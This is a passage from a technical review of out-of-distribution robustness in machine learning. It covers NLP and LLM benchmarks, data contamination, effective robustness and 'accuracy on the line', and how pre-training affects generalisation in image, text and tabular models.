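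| STS-B: headlines → other news sentences | 66.2 → −1.9 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
| SST-2 → IMDb | 87.5 → 78.0 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
| Yelp: American → Chinese | 88.0 → 87.2 | 90.8 → 91.0 | 93.0 → 90.8 |

The contrast is greatest in semantic similarity. When the test moved from image captions to video captions, the LSTM's score fell by over 35 points, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. But every model's score fell in the shift from headlines to other news sentences. RoBERTa lost 15.8 points and BERT Large lost 24.7, so pre-trained models could still generalise poorly even in this favourable set of tests.

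On MNLI, BERT Base was trained on telephone transcripts and scored 81.4% on other telephone transcripts, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. On Amazon reviews, it generalised well between similar kinds of clothing but poorly from baby clothes to music. BERT therefore handled most of these shifts, but the paper gives no scores for older models on either dataset, so the results do not show that pre-training was the reason.

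Yelp does allow the comparison, and pre-training made little difference to how much accuracy was lost. Averaged over all twelve pairs of cuisines, RoBERTa lost about 0.9 points, and so did a convolutional network using word2vec. RoBERTa was more accurate throughout, but reviews of Chinese and American restaurants are apparently so similar that even the older model lost little accuracy.

The ReCoRD results show another problem with measuring robustness by the generalisation gap. BERT Base lost 6.6 points when trained on CNN and tested on the Daily Mail, but gained 3.6 in the other direction, probably because the CNN questions are easier, as Hendrycks and colleagues note. A fairer comparison keeps the test set fixed and changes the training data. On Daily Mail questions, BERT Base scored 48.2% after training on the Daily Mail and 46.7% after training on CNN, a drop of 1.5 points. The older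 question-answering system dropped 1.1 points, so BERT has no advantage in robustness on this test. RoBERTa keeps its advantage on video captions, where training on image captions instead of video captions lowered its score by 0.6 points and the LSTM's by 47.6.

Among the transformers, larger versions of BERT and ALBERT did not have smaller gaps, although larger networks had often helped with images. Distillation, the imitation training that produced DistilBERT, sometimes made the gap larger. For example, DistilBERT lost 10.2 points from CNN to the Daily Mail. RoBERTa was more robust than BERT Large, which the researchers attributed to larger and more diverse pre-training data. That is plausible, but the comparison cannot separate the effects of the amount of data, its diversity, and other differences between the two models.

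### The detection test

The benchmark also tests whether a model can detect text unlike its training data. Hendrycks and colleagues trained models to classify SST-2 film reviews as positive or negative, then gave them text from five other datasets, including newsgroup posts about motorcycles and computer hardware. A post about a hard disk has no correct label, so ideally the model's confidence in its prediction would be low.

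As with ImageNet-O, the detector flags a text when the model's confidence in the most probable label falls below a threshold. The anomaly score for a text x is the negative of that confidence, −max p(y|x), where the maximum is over the possible labels y. This method is called maximum softmax probability. A review that the model classifies as positive with 99% confidence scores −0.99, and a text for which it gives positive and negative equal probability scores −0.5.

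To compare models, the researchers set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar texts, then measure the share of ordinary film reviews it also flags. This share is the false alarm rate at 95% recall, and lower is better. A detector that guesses at random would have a rate of 95%, since it flags both kinds of text equally often.

Averaged over the five datasets, the false alarm rate was 92.2% for the LSTM with word2vec, 63.1% for the best of the older models, and 30.5% for BERT Large. On the newsgroup posts, the bag-of-words model's rate was 100%, which is worse than chance, and it tended to be more confident on text about motorcycles than on text about films.

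RoBERTa, which generalised best, had an average false alarm rate of 43.0%, worse than both sizes of BERT and about the same as DistilBERT. The order changes if models are compared by the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar text has a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen film review. That probability was 88.7% for RoBERTa, 88.4% for BERT Large and 83.1% for DistilBERT. RoBERTa therefore separated most texts well but was confident about a minority of unfamiliar ones, which greatly raised its false alarm rate under the 95% requirement.

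How well a detector works also depends on how the text differs from the training data. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) distinguishes background shift, such as a change of genre, from semantic shift, such as the appearance of a new class. It compares detectors on 14 pairs of datasets and finds that, for background shift, methods that estimate how probable the text is consistently beat methods based on the classifier's confidence.

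### Why the transformers did better

Hendrycks and colleagues reject higher accuracy alone as an explanation for pre-trained transformers' robustness, and their film-review results support them. After training on IMDb, a convolutional network with word2vec and BERT Base scored 91.0% and 91.8% respectively on IMDb, but 83.0% and 87.6% on SST-2.

The amount of pre-training data is not a full explanation either. BERT learned from about 3 billion tokens (words or parts of words) and GloVe from about 840 billion, 280 times as many, but the models built on GloVe were much more fragile. GloVe supplies only one fixed vector per word, so the rest of the model has to learn from the task data how words combine, whereas BERT's pre-training sets the weights of nearly the whole network. More text might therefore still help a great deal when the model can store what it learns from it.

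The researchers also suggest that diverse data and self-supervised training may contribute. Self-supervised training takes its targets from the data itself, such as hidden words for the model to predict. Earlier work had found that it made image models more robust. But GloVe also learns from unlabelled text, so the lack of human labels does not distinguish BERT from GloVe.

The benchmark does not include a transformer trained from scratch on the task data as a control, so some of the benefit could come from the transformer design instead of the pre-training. The comparison between RoBERTa and BERT Large avoids most of this problem because their designs are so similar, and it is better evidence that pre-training data matter.

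### Harder tests: GLUE-X and BOSS

Two later benchmarks gave less favourable results. In *GLUE-X*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) objected mainly that earlier evaluations covered too few tasks. (This is a different group from the Yang, Zhang and colleagues of *Change is Hard*.) They took eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English language tests on which many models had already beaten the human baseline. They kept GLUE's training data, added 15 test datasets from other sources and evaluated 21 models.

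On average, the fine-tuned models lost 20.05% of their original score. The best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.18 to 74.62. Human annotators saw a few examples from the original data before they labelled the new data, and their score fell from 87.10 to 80.14.

Much of the human advantage comes from one task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical. People scored 58.98 on the new sentences, while ELECTRA-large scored 37.85. Without that task, the difference between their averages shrinks from 5.5 points to 3.3. On sentiment, where the test sets included IMDb, ELECTRA-large beat the annotators by 94.67 to 92.36. The human scores for three tasks were provisional.

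*GLUE-X* partly revises the earlier finding about size. The smallest version of T5, a transformer from Google, lost 18.57% of its score, while a version with twelve times as many weights lost 16.98%. The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa also did slightly better than the smaller ones. A benchmark with fewer tests could easily have missed such small differences.

In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, which introduced the BOSS benchmark, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) objected that the shifts were too mild. One of their examples is pairing SST-2 with IMDb. Both consist of film reviews, and the SST and IMDb collections had a similarity of 84.62 on a scale where identical datasets score 100. To calculate this, they used a language model to turn each text into a vector, averaged the vectors within each dataset, and compared the directions of the two averages.

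BOSS covers five tasks: sentiment analysis, toxic language detection, natural language inference, named entity recognition, and question answering. Each task has one large, varied training set and three shifted test sets. Yuan and colleagues chose at most one test set from each source of text, favouring those unlike the training set and those on which a trained model did worst.

A T5-large model trained on Amazon reviews classified sentiment with 90.94% accuracy on other Amazon reviews, 92.69% on IMDb, 75.16% on SST, 49.90% on tweets and 47.38% on DynaSent, a dataset that includes sentences written to fool models. The last three became the BOSS test sets for sentiment.

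Similarity to the Amazon reviews was a poor guide to difficulty. DynaSent scored 57.30 and IMDb only 36.67, yet the model failed on DynaSent and did well on IMDb. Part of the reason may be that IMDb has only positive and negative reviews, while the three sets in BOSS also have a neutral class, and neutral sentences are presumably easier to get wrong. Some of the apparent effect of distribution shift may therefore come from a harder task.

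As with ImageNet-A, the selection favours data on which a model failed, so the average drop in performance on BOSS does not show how much performance would fall with a typical change of data source. The 2020 shifts may have been mild, but so are many of the shifts that occur after a model is deployed.

Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023), in *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, show how much a model's apparent robustness depends on the choice of test. They collected pairs of training and test sets from 177 papers and fine-tuned 19 models. For 14 pairs, at least one model scored over 90% on the original test and lost no more than 3 points on the shifted one. Other tests remained very hard. PAWS, for example, uses sentence pairs that share most of their words but can differ in meaning. Among models at least 85% accurate at recognising duplicate questions, the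 highest score on PAWS was 50.9%.

### Testing large language models

Large language models can often do these tasks without fine-tuning, using instructions and a few examples in the prompt. Yuan and colleagues compared this approach, using models such as GPT-3.5, with fine-tuning. When there was enough task data, smaller fine-tuned models did much better on text similar to their training data. The large models did better on the shifted sets when they had examples in the prompt. This further suggests that training on a narrow dataset can reduce accuracy on other data.

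More recent work has questioned whether results on one shifted test set indicate results on others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned several sizes of two open models, OPT and OLMo 2, on 128 examples of an inference task and tested them on seven other datasets. After training on SNLI, the largest OPT scored 86.0% on MNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%. The largest OLMo 2 did better than OPT on PAWS, with 69.6%, but worse on SciTail, with 60.7% against OPT's 76.8%.

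They also saved each model at several points during fine-tuning and checked whether versions that did unusually well on one shifted dataset, meaning better than a curve fitted to the model's accuracy on the original task would predict, also did unusually well on another. The relationship was positive for some pairs of datasets and negative for others, and the same pair could show a positive relationship in one model and a negative one in another. A good result on one shifted dataset is therefore weak evidence about the next, even for the same task.

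For models that reason, researchers also test shifts in the structure of a problem. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, studied models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Their explanation is that a long, unfamiliar problem may consist entirely of familiar steps. They prove that the expected loss on a problem of T steps is at most

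C × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

where Rᵢ is the expected loss on step i when all the earlier steps are correct. C depends on how many tokens the model writes per step but not on the number of steps. Errors still add up. If each step fails 2% of the time, independently, and any failure spoils the answer, nine steps fail about 17% of the time, close to the 18% obtained by adding the nine error rates.

Liang and colleagues created a task in which a model applies operations to strings of Greek letters, such as reversing or duplicating them. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on three-step problems. It solved 99.3% of new three-step problems and 79.3% of nine-step ones when it wrote out the steps, compared with 75.9% and 5.1% when it was trained to give only the final answer. In another experiment, one operation appeared in training only by itself, and accuracy on nine-step problems was between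 67% and 87%, depending on the operation.

The same study includes GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers kept this test set fixed and changed the training data, which avoids the difficulty that complicated the ReCoRD results. They chose 30,000 worked solutions from a larger collection, MetaMathQA, either at random or because they differed from GSM8K in topic, complexity (number of steps) or the size of the answer.

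| Training examples | Llama 2 7B (%) | Qwen2.5 3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.1 | 79.2 |
| Different topics | 37.5 | 78.6 |
| Different complexity | 36.6 | 79.5 |
| Different size of answer | 38.7 | 79.1 |

No shift lowered the score by more than 2.6 points. Liang and colleagues describe these as shifts within one family of data, and they are probably mild. The measure of topic, for example, compares a problem's keywords with the 20 most common keywords in GSM8K, so a problem could score as different while requiring the same arithmetic. Qwen2.5 also solved 64.4% of the test before any fine-tuning, so its stable scores may reflect what it learned in pre-training more than generalisation from the 30,000 examples. Llama 2 started at 2.5%, so its results are better evidence of generalisation from the task data.

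### When the pre-training text is undisclosed

In the 2020 benchmark, "out-of-distribution" meant different from the task data. A model that works from a prompt alone may have no task data, so its inputs can only be compared with the pre-training text. Yang and colleagues pointed out that this makes the term hard to define for models such as ChatGPT, whose developers do not disclose that text.

Many evaluations instead assume that their test data is out-of-distribution. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) explicitly makes this assumption about its benchmark datasets for the models it tests. The testing service in *aiXamine* (2025) uses 9,592 sentences based on SST-2, some with altered words, such as "doth" for "do", and others paraphrased in a different style. These sentences may be unlike modern film reviews, but a broad collection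 of English training text almost certainly includes Shakespeare.

The older benchmarks have the same problem. The 2025 survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* still recommends BOSS, whose datasets were all public by 2023 and could be in the pre-training data of any later model. GPT-3 wrote the text in two of BOSS's test sets. Yuan and colleagues used them to test GPT-3.5, for which GPT-3's style was probably not much of a shift.

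As with the recent scores on ImageNet-R, a high score on such a test may be due to similar examples in the pre-training data rather than good generalisation. A low score is also ambiguous, because a model can fail on familiar material when the task is hard.

OLMo 2's pre-training data are open, but Boglioni and colleagues found it harder than they had anticipated to search them for their test sets, because most methods need enormous indexes for such a large collection. They tried two methods of detecting memorisation from the models' behaviour. Most of the results were inconclusive, though the tests did suggest that the models had not memorised the datasets outright.

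*The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (2026) describes a competition to develop better methods for detecting whether a file of computer code was in a model's training data. The organisers supplied files that StarCoder2, a code model, had trained on, and others that were neither exact nor near copies of its training files. They also tested the entries on a second model, because a detector that works only where the answer is already known would be of little use.

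Even a perfect detector of this kind would show only whether the model had seen a particular file, not whether it had seen thousands of similar ones. Researchers have studied this problem more directly in image data, where they can search open collections and remove whole categories of pictures. Invented tasks such as the one with Greek letters partly avoid this problem for text. The exact tasks are unlikely to appear in pre-training data, but reversing and duplicating strings are common programming exercises, and the model has probably seen many of those.

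## Measuring robustness separately from accuracy

Most of the benchmarks described so far report each model's accuracy on reference data and on shifted data. Neither the accuracy on shifted data nor the difference between the two shows how robust a model is. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that scores 80% on reference data and 75% on shifted data, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores higher on shifted data, but its accuracy drops by 14 points rather than 5, and its 1-point lead may come entirely from being a better classifier in general.

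Ranking models by how much accuracy they lose under distribution shift can also mislead. A model that guesses at random loses no accuracy, and the ResNet-50 with the smallest drop on ImageNet-R was less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 on both photographs and renditions. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model's accuracy under shift with the typical accuracy of models that score the same on the reference data.

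### Accuracy on the line

Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. One shifted test set was ImageNetV2, new photographs that some of the same researchers had collected in 2019 by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. The baseline was 78 standard models, trained only on the usual ImageNet training set and without any special method for robustness. All of them did worse on the new photographs than on the old ones, but a straight line predicted their accuracy on the new photographs from their accuracy on the old ones almost perfectly (r² = 1.00 after rounding). On ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes, r² was 0.95.

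Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found similar lines in a much larger experiment with over 3,000 models. These included older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests, which fell on the same lines as neural networks. For models that classify satellite images, the line relating accuracy on images from 2002 to 2013 to accuracy on later images had an r² of 0.98. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, changing a network's size, training it for longer or adding more training images of the same kind moved it along the line but not off it.

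The lines are straight only on a rescaled axis. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a trend in plain percentages has to bend near the top. Miller and colleagues used the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Probit(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 95% becomes 1.64. On this scale, an improvement from 90% to 95% is as large as one from 50% to 64%. Taori and colleagues used the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), which has a similar effect.

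Miller and colleagues also worked out a simple case in which a line must appear. Suppose there are two equally common classes, and their examples form round Gaussian clouds with spread σ, centred on the points μ and −μ. A linear classifier with weights θ decides by the sign of θ·x. If ‖θ‖ is the length of θ, then

probit(reference accuracy) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)

Now let the shift move the centres to ±(aμ + bΔ), where Δ is a random direction, and change the spread to cσ. Substituting these values gives

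probit(shifted accuracy) = (a/c) × probit(reference accuracy) + b(θ·Δ) / (cσ‖θ‖)

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any θ chosen independently of it, so the last term is close to zero. That leaves a straight line with slope a/c, the same for every linear classifier. Real images are far more complicated, but the example shows how pre-training could lift a model above the line. If the pre-training data contain information about Δ, the last term need not be small.

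### Effective robustness

Effective robustness is a model's distance above or below the trend. For a model f, Taori and colleagues define it as

ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(reference accuracy of f)

where β is the function fitted to the baseline models. Both accuracies are in ordinary percentages, and the rescaling is only for fitting the line.

Here is an invented example. Suppose the baseline models follow the trend

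probit(shifted) = 0.9 × probit(reference) − 0.5

For a reference accuracy of 80%, the right-hand side is 0.9 × 0.842 − 0.5 = 0.258. Since Φ(0.258) is about 0.602, the trend predicts a shifted accuracy of 60.2%. A model with 80% on reference data and 70% on shifted data therefore has an effective robustness of 9.8 points. Another model scores 90% on reference data and 72% on shifted data. Its shifted accuracy is higher than the first model's, but the trend predicts 74.3%, so its effective robustness is −2.3 points.

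The gap also changes along the trend line. A baseline model with 80% accuracy loses 19.8 points, and one with 95% accuracy loses 11.3. Both have an effective robustness of zero because they lie on the line, even though the second has a much smaller gap.

A method with positive effective robustness is not necessarily useful, because it might lower both standard and shifted accuracy and still leave the model above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also calculate relative robustness, which is a model's shifted accuracy with the method minus its shifted accuracy without it. One of their tests uses short stretches of video and counts a model's worst prediction among neighbouring frames. On this test, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the average relative robustness for ResNet-50s was −8.5 points, meaning that adversarial training made them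 less accurate on the videos on average.

Taori and colleagues fitted two lines to the ImageNet-A results because a single line does not fit them. Models less accurate than ResNet-50, the network used to filter the photographs, score close to the chance level of 0.5%. Among more accurate models, each additional percentage point on ordinary ImageNet photographs comes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A.

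### Synthetic and natural shifts

Taori and colleagues found little evidence that training models to cope with artificially corrupted images also prepares them for natural changes, although many researchers had hoped it would. Among models with extra training data or a method meant to improve robustness, effective robustness on corrupted images had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. One ResNet-50, trained on four of ImageNet-C's corruptions, had an effective robustness of 13.3 points on corrupted images and 0.05 points on ImageNetV2.

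Some individual corruptions seemed better predictors. One version of the brightness test had a correlation of 0.56 with ImageNetV2. But a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered brightness had an effective robustness of −0.28 points on ImageNetV2, hardly different from the −0.36 of a similar network without that training. The correlation is therefore no reason to expect training on such images to help.

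Only larger and more varied training data improved robustness on several natural shifts, and it did not do so reliably. The most accurate model in the comparison was trained on 300 million additional images collected by Google. Its effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 1.1 points, meaning its accuracy fell by 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6. A ResNet-101 trained on the same collection had slightly negative effective robustness, at −0.23 points.

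Hendrycks and colleagues responded with ImageNet-R and Real Blurry Images, which contain images that nobody altered for the test. AugMix and DeepAugment together cut ResNet-50's error by 10.7 percentage points on the renditions in ImageNet-R and by 7 on the blurry photographs. Better accuracy on ordinary photographs cannot explain the gain on renditions, since error on such photographs of the same classes rose slightly, to 8.0%. The researchers took these results as clear evidence against the view that such methods cannot help with natural shifts.

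Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their comparison and confirmed the result. With both augmentations, ResNet-50 had an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R, and a larger ResNeXt-101 had 11.2. On ImageNetV2 the figures were −0.08 and 0.25 points, and DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ObjectNet either. Hendrycks and colleagues found something similar on StreetView, where DeepAugment raised ResNet-50's error on French shops by 2.4 points.

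The two groups' data are compatible, and their positions mostly are too. Taori and colleagues had written that current methods were often, but not always, ineffective on natural shifts. ImageNet-R and the blurry photographs are among the exceptions, probably because they differ from ImageNet in the texture and fine detail that augmentation changes. The ImageNetV2 photographs were collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure, so they presumably have much the same textures. What a shift changes therefore seems to matter more than whether it is synthetic or natural.

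Corruption tests also predict performance on renditions better or worse depending on how the models were trained. The correlation between effective robustness on corruptions and on ImageNet-R was 0.35 across all the models with special training or extra data, but 0.76 without the adversarially trained models and those with extra data. A good ImageNet-C score is therefore useful evidence about performance on renditions when it comes from data augmentation, but it is weak evidence about most other natural shifts.

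### Pre-trained models and the choice of baseline

Pre-training can raise accuracy on shifted data without adding effective robustness. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned networks pre-trained on ImageNet and compared them with networks trained only on the task data. For CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, the pre-trained networks were more accurate on both reference and shifted data but stayed on the same line as the other networks.

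On photographs from wildlife cameras, the pretrained networks followed a different line. The test photographs came from cameras in new places, with different angles, lighting and backgrounds. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints may have prepared the networks for new camera positions, which would help little with satellite images because they are all taken from above. They did not test this explanation.

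Models used without fine-tuning also departed from the usual trend. ImageNet includes all ten CIFAR-10 classes, so Miller and colleagues could apply ImageNet networks to CIFAR-10 directly. The networks were still somewhat less accurate on a newer copy of the test set than on the original, but the gap was smaller than the trend would predict. This suggests that part of the usual drop in accuracy comes from fitting the task data closely, which would also help to explain why models tend to lose effective robustness during fine-tuning.

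A more basic problem is that when models have different training data, which ones appear more robust can depend on the reference test. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million image-text pairs, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test set. The YFCC models mostly lay above the ImageNet models' line and appeared more robust when ImageNet was the reference test, but the ImageNet models appeared more robust when the reference test was drawn from YFCC. A model tends to score lower on a reference test unlike its own training data, so the trend predicts a lower score on the shifted data, which the model then exceeds.

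Shi and colleagues proposed predicting shifted accuracy from two reference tests, one for each source of training data:

logit(shifted) = w₁ × logit(reference 1) + w₂ × logit(reference 2) + b

They estimated w₁, w₂ and b from models trained on either source or on mixtures of the two. In the comparison of ImageNet with LAION, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation in accuracy on ImageNet-R, a test set of renditions, while the two reference tests together explained 98%. Using both reference tests instead of ImageNet alone reduced the LAION models' average effective robustness over four shifted test sets from 5.96 points to zero. For the YFCC models, in their own comparison, it fell from 2.59 points to 0.77.

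Some publicly released CLIP models, which Shi and colleagues had not used to fit the trend, kept part of their advantage when a second reference test was added. Those trained on LAION had an effective robustness on ImageNet-R of 39.8 points with one reference test and 7.5 with two.

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are generally no more robust than standard classifiers. That is true by their measure, but the LAION models still recognise many more renditions than ImageNet models with the same ImageNet accuracy. Test images drawn from LAION probably include some drawings, so adjusting for accuracy on them may remove the benefit a user wants. A result of zero means that the two reference scores predict the shifted score, but pre-training on LAION could still have made a difference.

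The method also requires knowing the training data, so it can't be used on models whose data is undisclosed, such as OpenAI's original CLIP. The labels for the YFCC and LAION tests came from automatically matching captions with class names, so some are presumably wrong.

### When the trend weakens or reverses

Effective robustness has little meaning if the baseline models do not follow a trend. Miller and colleagues found a clear case of this in Camelyon17, a dataset for detecting tumours in tissue slides. Among models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, the chance level, to 95%. ImageNet pre-training did not tighten the relationship between the two accuracies. Strong data augmentation reduced the variation but did not remove it.

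Random noise weakened the trend for CIFAR-10 too. The line's r² was 0.44 when the noise was independent in every pixel, but 0.93 when the noise had the same pattern of variation as the images. The Gaussian example predicts this difference, because a straight line appears there only if the shift scales the existing variation up or down without changing its shape.

To see how common such exceptions are, Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks. All were pre-trained on ImageNet, and they covered nine designs. The researchers formed 172 pairs of reference and shifted datasets from 36 image datasets, and found four patterns:

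| Pattern | Example (training data → shifted data) | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | clip art → sketches | Reference accuracy predicts shifted accuracy |
| Vertical line | sketches → photographs | Models with nearly equal reference accuracy differ widely on shifted data |
| Horizontal line near zero | infographics → quick drawings | No model generalises |
| No clear trend | wildlife photographs from one location → another | Reference accuracy says little about shifted accuracy |

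The rising line appeared for only some of the pairs. But reference accuracy predicted shifted accuracy better than the other measures that need only reference data, and Wenzel and colleagues never found that higher reference accuracy systematically went with lower shifted accuracy. Choosing the model with the best reference accuracy is therefore sensible when nothing else is available, although it hardly narrows the choice in the vertical pattern.

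Accuracy on other shifted datasets for the same task was a better predictor, and it added information beyond reference accuracy. Boglioni and colleagues found no consistency between shifted datasets in their language models, so this finding may not extend to text.

Their results also bear on the dispute over synthetic tests. Across models, accuracy on corrupted images largely tracked reference accuracy, and combining the two did little to improve predictions of accuracy on natural shifts. Corruption tests were more informative for models trained on artificial images, such as sketches, and tested on real ones than for models trained on real images and tested on artificial ones.

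With enough mislabelled training data, the trend can even reverse. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 400 ImageNet networks on satellite images where region was a spurious feature for the label, and randomly corrupted the labels with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher reference accuracy went with lower shifted accuracy. The relationship was positive when the labels were clean or when training stopped before the networks had memorised the wrong labels, so the spurious feature alone was not enough to reverse the trend.

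Sanyal and colleagues attribute the reversal to models memorising wrong labels. Nothing relevant in an image supports a wrong label, so the model must rely on irrelevant details. Each detail has a small influence that may hardly matter on reference data, but the errors add up if a shift changes many details at once. More training data also brings more wrong labels to memorise. In a simulation with linear classifiers and some wrong labels, adding data raised accuracy on reference data but lowered it on shifted data. Web data contain many labelling errors, but the simulation's error rate was extreme. Wenzel and colleagues also found no reversal in any of their 172 pairs.

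Developers often have no labels for the shifted data, so they cannot directly check whether accuracy follows a linear trend. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers an indirect check that needs no labels. Where accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of networks give the same answer tends to follow one too.

*ODP-Bench* (2025) compares methods for estimating a model's accuracy on shifted data without labels, and finds that they fail on subpopulation shifts where an attribute is strongly correlated with the class. On subpopulations without such a correlation, five of the methods ranked models fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. These estimates can therefore mislead developers when a model relies on a spurious correlation.

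### Pre-trained models for tables

Most of this evidence comes from images, but *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models pre-trained on many tables. A user gives such a model a table's labelled rows, and it predicts the labels of new rows without updating its weights. The models had to predict loan repayment when the share of people who repay changes, high lead levels in children's blood when household poverty changes, and voting in the American South from data on other regions.

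The scores are areas under the ROC curve rather than accuracies. This is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Loza and colleagues grouped the models by the tables used to pre-train them:

| Pre-training tables | Median score on shifted data | Mean loss from the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.78 | 0.019 |
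| Mixed | 0.775 | 0.015 |
| Synthetic | 0.77 | 0.012 |

The models in the "real" group scored slightly higher on shifted data, but their scores fell at least as much as the others' did. Loza and colleagues conclude that these models' advantage comes from better general performance, and that pre-training on real tables does not make a model more robust. They did not calculate effective robustness, but they report that no model consistently scored above or below the overall trend between reference and shifted scores.

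The comparison between groups is weak evidence about pre-training because the models also differ in design and the "mixed" group contains only one model. The paper also places Google's TabFM in the "real" group but describes it as trained on synthetic tables. TabFM and LimiX, one of the "synthetic" models, have no results for the voting data, where losses were smallest, so the group averages do not cover the same tests. Losses varied more clearly with the type of shift than with the type of pre-training, and were largest on the lead data.

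## Which failures pre-training can prevent and which it cannot

In 2018 Kaiming He and two colleagues argued that pre-training on ImageNet mainly saves time. On tasks such as finding objects in photographs, networks trained from random weights caught up with pre-trained ones given enough training, even with only 10% of the task data. Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika replied in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) that pre-training can make a network more robust even when it leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged.

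Hendrycks and colleagues pre-trained networks on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR-10 images, then fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Their clearest result concerns adversarially altered images. The usual defence is adversarial training, which generates such images at every training step and trains the network on them. They did this during both pre-training and fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

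| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, adversarial | CIFAR-100, unaltered | CIFAR-100, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from scratch | 96.0 | 0.0 | 81.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, from scratch | 87.3 | 45.8 | 59.1 | 24.3 |
| Adversarial, with pre-training | 87.1 | 57.4 | 59.2 | 33.5 |

Pre-training with adversarial images raised accuracy on such images by 11.6 and 9.2 points and hardly changed accuracy on unaltered ones. The gain did not depend on pre-training on the same kinds of object. In a test with smaller networks, removing 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 from the pre-training data lowered accuracy by only about one point. Pre-training without adversarial images gave no substantial protection, so the training had to target the particular kind of robustness needed later.

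The same study found that pre-training also helped when some of the CIFAR-10 training labels were replaced with random ones, cutting the error rate, averaged over all levels of corruption, from 28.7% to 15.9%. When some classes were up to 20 times rarer than others, it cut error from 23.7% to 8.0% in one setting. It also brought the networks' confidence closer to their real accuracy and made unfamiliar images easier to detect.

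However, only the adversarial comparison holds ordinary accuracy constant. In the test with rare classes, pre-training cut the error rate from 15.8% to 7.2% even in the mildest setting, so these networks were better classifiers in general. None of the accuracy tests used images from a new source, such as another hospital or country. The 2019 results therefore do not show which changes in the data pre-training protects against.

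### Why the starting weights can matter

Cohen-Wang and colleagues began by asking why pre-training helped much more on one test set than on another. They compared 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet with 55 pre-trained models fine-tuned on ImageNet. The largest of the 55 had a billion weights and was pre-trained on two billion image-text pairs. They measured each model's effective robustness, which is its accuracy above the trend for models trained from scratch. On ImageNetV2, a set of photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's procedure, none of the pre-trained models exceeded 1.80 points. On ImageNet Sketch, a set of about 50,000 sketches of ImageNet's classes, some of the same models gained much more.

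Their explanation starts from logistic regression, a linear classifier that gives an input x a single score, w·x, where w is the list of weights. The probability it gives to the positive label is 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x)). With labels y of +1 or −1, the loss on the task data is

L(w) = Σ log(1 + e^(−y(w·x)))

where the sum runs over all the training examples. Gradient descent starts from some initial weights and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Pre-training affects the result only through those initial weights.

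The theorem needs two assumptions about the task data. First, all the inputs lie in a subspace, W_ref, with fewer dimensions than the full input space. A simple case is a feature that is zero in every training example. Second, some finite set of weights minimises the loss. This rules out data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, because larger weights would then always lower the loss a little further. With a suitable step size, gradient descent ends at

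w = w*_ref + (the part of the initial weights orthogonal to W_ref)

where w*_ref depends only on the task data.

The reason is visible in the formula for a step. Each step is proportional to

Σ y x / (1 + e^(y(w·x)))

which is a sum of training inputs, each multiplied by a number. Every training input lies in W_ref, so every step does too, and the part of the weights orthogonal to W_ref never changes. This part has no effect on training either. Its product with every task input is zero, so it alters neither the model's predictions on the task data nor the steps that follow from them. Within W_ref the loss curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point, w*_ref, which gradient descent approaches from any start.

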